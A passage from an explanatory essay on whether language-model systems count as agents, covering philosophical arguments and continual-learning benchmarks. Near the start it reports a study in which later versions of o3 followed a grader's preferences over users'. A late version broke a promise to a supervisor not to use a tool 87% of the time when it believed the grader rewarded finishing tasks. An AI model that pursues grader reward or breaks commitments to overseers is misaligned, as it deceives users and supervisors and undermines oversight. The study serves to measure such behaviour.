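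Butlin's 2022 reason for excluding language models therefore doesn't apply to this model. On Butlin's theory, it is an agent when it plays Sokoban. Whether the model is acting when it answers a question about train times is less clear, because its training on puzzles may have nothing to do with the answer.

Training on outcomes also leaves open which outcome a model pursues. The grader, the program that scores a model's attempts in training, usually rewards what users want, so a model that pursues only the grader's reward can look just like one that serves the user. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They did this with four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training.

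Telling a model what the grader prefers might not work, because the model could treat the claim as false or detect that it is being tested. The team instead trained copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users who prefer single ones. For another copy, the preferences were reversed. The choice doesn't affect how the code runs, so if both copies use the grader's style, they are following the grader's preference over the users'.

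The team made 36 copies of each version, covering three aspects of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader over each of the other three more than earlier versions did. The versions differed much less when the documents set two of the others against each other, so it is unlikely that the later versions had merely learned the documents better.

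In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. Copies of the late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, but only 9% of the time if the documents said the reverse. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of these beliefs thus rose from 16 percentage points to 78.

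The trend was weaker on some of the coding tests. Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models they had trained to favour a particular party. It mostly identified the right party, but on three of four tests it showed a model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. The team thinks this model's training had not worked well. Even if the method is biased towards the grader, a constant bias wouldn't explain why later versions of o3 scored higher than earlier ones.

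This experiment resembles the devaluation test on rats. The researchers changed what the model believed about the results of an action, then observed its behaviour without giving any reward it could learn from. A habit of breaking promises would have persisted after the belief changed. The late version's behaviour instead depended on what it expected the grader to reward, which is good evidence of goal-directed control, though the goal may not be the one its developers wanted.

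### Arguments that language models are not agents

Some philosophers think that no amount of training on outcomes would make a language model an agent. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024; journal version 2025) applies three conditions that Barandiaran and two other colleagues set out in 2009. They require an agent to be an individual that produces itself, a source of its own activity and a source of its own norms.

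According to Barandiaran and Almendros, a language model is not an individual in this sense, because its own activity doesn't produce it or even directly affect it. Conversations leave its weights unchanged, whereas a cell has to keep rebuilding its membrane. They also say that the model doesn't generate its own goals and only partly counts as the source of its interactions. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", but they add that it can take part in purposeful tasks and change how people act.

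Some of these points apply only to the model on its own. When a system keeps notes, its activity affects it, and a system that uses tools may work for hours after one instruction. But no current system keeps itself in existence as a cell does, and these systems get their goals from developers and users. That stops them from being agents only if agents must create their own norms. Butlin thinks a history of learning is enough to set a standard of success, and Dennett would add that people didn't choose the goals natural selection gave them.

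*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) describes agents as systems that things can be "up to", and doesn't require them to be alive or conscious. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. By this standard, an agent's actions and the goals it forms must always depend on its surroundings, the ways it can interact with them, and its accessible history, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual. Its actions and goals must in turn change these three factors. Single-celled organisms don't qualify because their reactions depend on what kind of organism they are and not on what has happened to them, so Burge's paramecium would not be an agent.

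Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the language models of 2024 were not agents either, but they saw a way forward in combining the memory of some simulated characters, which recall and reflect on past days, with the abilities of Coscientist, a system that plans and runs chemistry experiments. Tool-using systems that keep lasting notes come close to this combination, so the objection is weaker now than in 2024. It still partly applies to goals, because a system's notes usually affect how it pursues a goal, such as booking a ticket, and seldom whether it has that goal.

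Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that we can say a system has goals only if we can identify which thing has them and tell whether the same thing still exists later. A language model keeps no record from one use to the next, may give different answers to the same question, reacts to small changes in wording and interacts with the world only through text. If two people are booking tickets through the same model, it isn't obvious whether this involves one agent, two or none. Adding earlier text to the input helps, but what persists then depends on whoever decides which text to keep.

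However, a system can have a memory even if one of its parts doesn't. The formula for Q-learning keeps no record, but the table of estimates it updates does. Unpredictability is a matter of degree, and the best model in *Humanity's First Exam* rarely got a question right on one try and wrong on another. Perrier and Bennett are right that counting agents is difficult when thousands of copies of a model run at once, but this doesn't show that there are no agents, just as the difficulty of counting clouds doesn't show that there are no clouds.

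*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a boundary inside systems built on language models, between the learned model and the runtime that engineers write for it. It calls this boundary the "cut", by analogy with Descartes's division between mind and body. Brains evolved to control bodies, and their predictions serve that control, whereas developers of language models start with prediction and add control afterwards. The runtime determines which tools exist, what goes into memory, how often to retry and when to stop, and the model has information about any of this only if the runtime puts it into text.

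The system's response to the failed booking may reflect the runtime's rules rather than the model. If the runtime stops after three errors, the system may give up even though the model would have continued. If the runtime retries until a ticket arrives, the system's persistence comes from a loop an engineer wrote, much like the legendary wasp's. To find out whether the model pursues the ticket, an observer would have to vary the runtime's rules and see what the model does.

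According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, separating the model from its runtime makes it easy to give the model new tools, record what it does and restrict it. But small changes in how the runtime words or arranges its messages can change the system's behaviour, even when the task is the same. The model may also misjudge whether its actions will work, because it learned mainly from records of what people did. Reinforcement learning can reduce this problem without removing the separation. The paper contrasts such systems with integrated agents, which would learn to manage their own memory and decide when to stop, but would be harder for people to inspect and control.

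A tool-using system may still be an agent even though its model and runtime are separate. Neither can book a ticket alone, which is a reason to consider them together. The runtime is an ordinary program and, unlike a thermostat's designers, it is at work whenever the system is running.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) examines the step at which a language model picks a token. If the model gives 25/04 a probability of 0.7 and 04/25 a probability of 0.3, a random number determines which one it writes. Keshet argues that this randomness makes the output unpredictable but doesn't make the system its author. To be morally responsible, a system would have to make commitments, regard its actions as its own, and have internal states that mean something to it. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is broken, not mistaken, and Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model.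 Even a model that writes several solutions and selects the most common one doesn't endorse it.

Keshet is right that drawing a random number is not choosing. But if a system chooses at all, it presumably does so when it calculates the token probabilities. Engineers can also make the runtime always take the most probable token, which removes the randomness but doesn't show whether the system is an agent.

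Keshet also says that developers don't use sampling in training. This is true of training on existing text, but reinforcement learning samples the model's own attempts and changes the weights according to how they turn out. The probability of 0.7 may therefore be high because earlier attempts with 25/04 succeeded. Keshet is also mainly concerned with moral responsibility, which is a much higher standard than agency, since a rat that presses a lever is acting even though nobody blames it.

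### Measuring improvement from one task to the next

A system's scores may rise over a series of tasks because the later tasks are easier, so researchers compare a system that keeps its history with a copy that starts every task afresh. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) makes this comparison on series of 100 tasks, letting the system store reusable skills after each one. The tasks also have to be unfamiliar. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) points out that a model that gets better at a familiar task may only be recovering something it learned before its release.

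*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains six series of tasks built around facts that a system can discover only by doing the tasks. In one series, the system answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The system may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer.

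The researchers measured how much of the available improvement each system achieved thanks to its history:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{with history}} - r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{without}}}$$

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full text of its earlier work in its input, had an average gain of 25.4%. When the same model used its own notes instead, its gain was 18.2%. A more elaborate system that kept a "playbook" of lessons for GPT-5.4 gained only 8.6% and cost the most to run. Another memory program did as well with GPT-5.4 as the full text did, at about 20%, so stored memories are not always worse than the full text. But every summary leaves something out, and it's impossible to be certain what a system will need later.

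These systems learned most when forecasting sales and mapping radio signals. The best system hardly improved at playing poker, working with an unfamiliar codebase or drawing conclusions from medical studies. Asawa and colleagues think misleading correlations hindered the systems in the medical task.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested newer models on machine-learning work, which AI companies increasingly automate. Five systems worked through series of three to five problems, such as forecasting traffic or finding a formula that fits some data, with 30 minutes for each problem. One copy of each system kept its files and conversation from earlier problems, and the other started each problem without them.

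The researchers averaged the best score so far over the whole half-hour, which rewards speed as well as quality. A system that reaches a score of 80 after three minutes averages 72, while one that takes twelve minutes averages 48. All five systems did better on this measure when they kept their history, as the table shows, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better solutions.

| Model | Gain in average score over the half-hour | Gain in final score |
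|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

A history mostly helped systems produce a working solution sooner, up to nine minutes sooner for Kimi K3, and in some cases a better first solution. It did not make them better at improving that solution afterwards. The copies without a history usually caught up, and the average lead shrank from 24 points after a quarter of the time to about one at the end. The strongest models had less to gain because they already found good solutions without help. Qin and colleagues ran each comparison only once, except for those with GPT-5.6-Sol, so the small differences in final scores may be due to chance.

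They also tested whether the systems' own notes helped. Each new session received notes from earlier problems in the same series, notes from an unrelated series, or no notes. Compared with unrelated notes, relevant notes gave three of the four models better first solutions but lower average scores over the half-hour. They gave Sonnet 4.6 worse first solutions but a higher average score. For two of the models, unrelated notes improved the final result about as much as relevant ones did, so part of the benefit may come from general advice about how to work rather than from anything the system had discovered about the problem.

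*RetroAgent* shows what happens when a model learns through both notes and weights. After each attempt in training, the model writes down a lesson and estimates how much of the task it completed. It earns a bonus if this estimate $\phi$ is higher than the best average success rate so far on that task, $\Phi$:

$$R_{\text{bonus}} = \max(0,\; \phi - \Phi)$$

In a simulated online shop, for example, an attempt might find the right product but fail to buy it. If the model rates the attempt's progress at 0.6 and the best success rate so far is 0.4, the failed attempt still earns a reward of 0.2. The model gets relevant lessons from its memory in half of its later attempts. The training program updates the model's weights after every group of attempts.

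The trained model bought the right product in 82.3% of tests, against 66.9% for a model trained with ordinary GRPO. It still succeeded in 77.1% without access to its lessons, so about two thirds of the improvement was in its weights. In a separate comparison, the effect of the lessons depended on how they were selected. Adding those from the most similar tasks lowered success from 74.7% to 70.1%. Selecting lessons by both similarity and past usefulness, with a bonus for rarely used ones like the bonus UCB gives to rarely pulled levers, raised it to 78.6%.

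Zhang and colleagues also report that the model solved 99.0% of the shopping tasks within three tries, which they describe as rapid adaptation. But a system that learns nothing between tries also gets more chances. If every task were equally hard and the tries were independent, a success rate of 82.3% per try would give

$$1 - 0.177^3 \approx 99.4\%$$

The model trained with ordinary GRPO reached 97.1% within three tries, so these figures are weak evidence that the model learned from its failures during the test. The evidence about what it learned in training is stronger.

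Longer series of professional tasks remain difficult. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels that build on one another, and a system must pass one level to reach the next. The best system passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. A system that fails the fourth level may still have learned from the first three, since the work may have been too hard for it.

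### Noticing that something has changed

*Continual Learning Bench* renames tables and changes the format of some columns halfway through its database task. A query that uses an old table name fails immediately, but one that reads a reformatted column may return a plausible wrong answer. Asawa and colleagues report that systems often kept relying on incorrect early conclusions even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

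To study how systems cope with such changes, the researchers divided each system's gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first problem after a change, when only knowledge from before the change can help. Plasticity is the gain on the problems after that, when the system can learn from new feedback. Sonnet 4.6 with its own notes had the highest stability but adapted less well to new information. GPT-5.4 with the full text of its earlier work had almost no stability, so nearly all of its improvement came from working repeatedly under the same conditions.

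Both parts measure performance, so they don't show whether a system detected that the database had changed. Like the forgetting methods for levers, a system that always favoured its most recent results could recover after the change without detecting it.

That strategy does badly on the task of mapping radio signals. Over 90 scans, the system has to list all the channels that transmitters use, including those of transmitters that are currently silent. The set of channels never changes, although different transmitters become active at different stages. A system that deletes a channel whenever its transmitter goes quiet will do badly on this task, and one that keeps using an old table name will do badly on the database task. To do well on both, a system has to work out whether something it no longer observes is gone or only silent.
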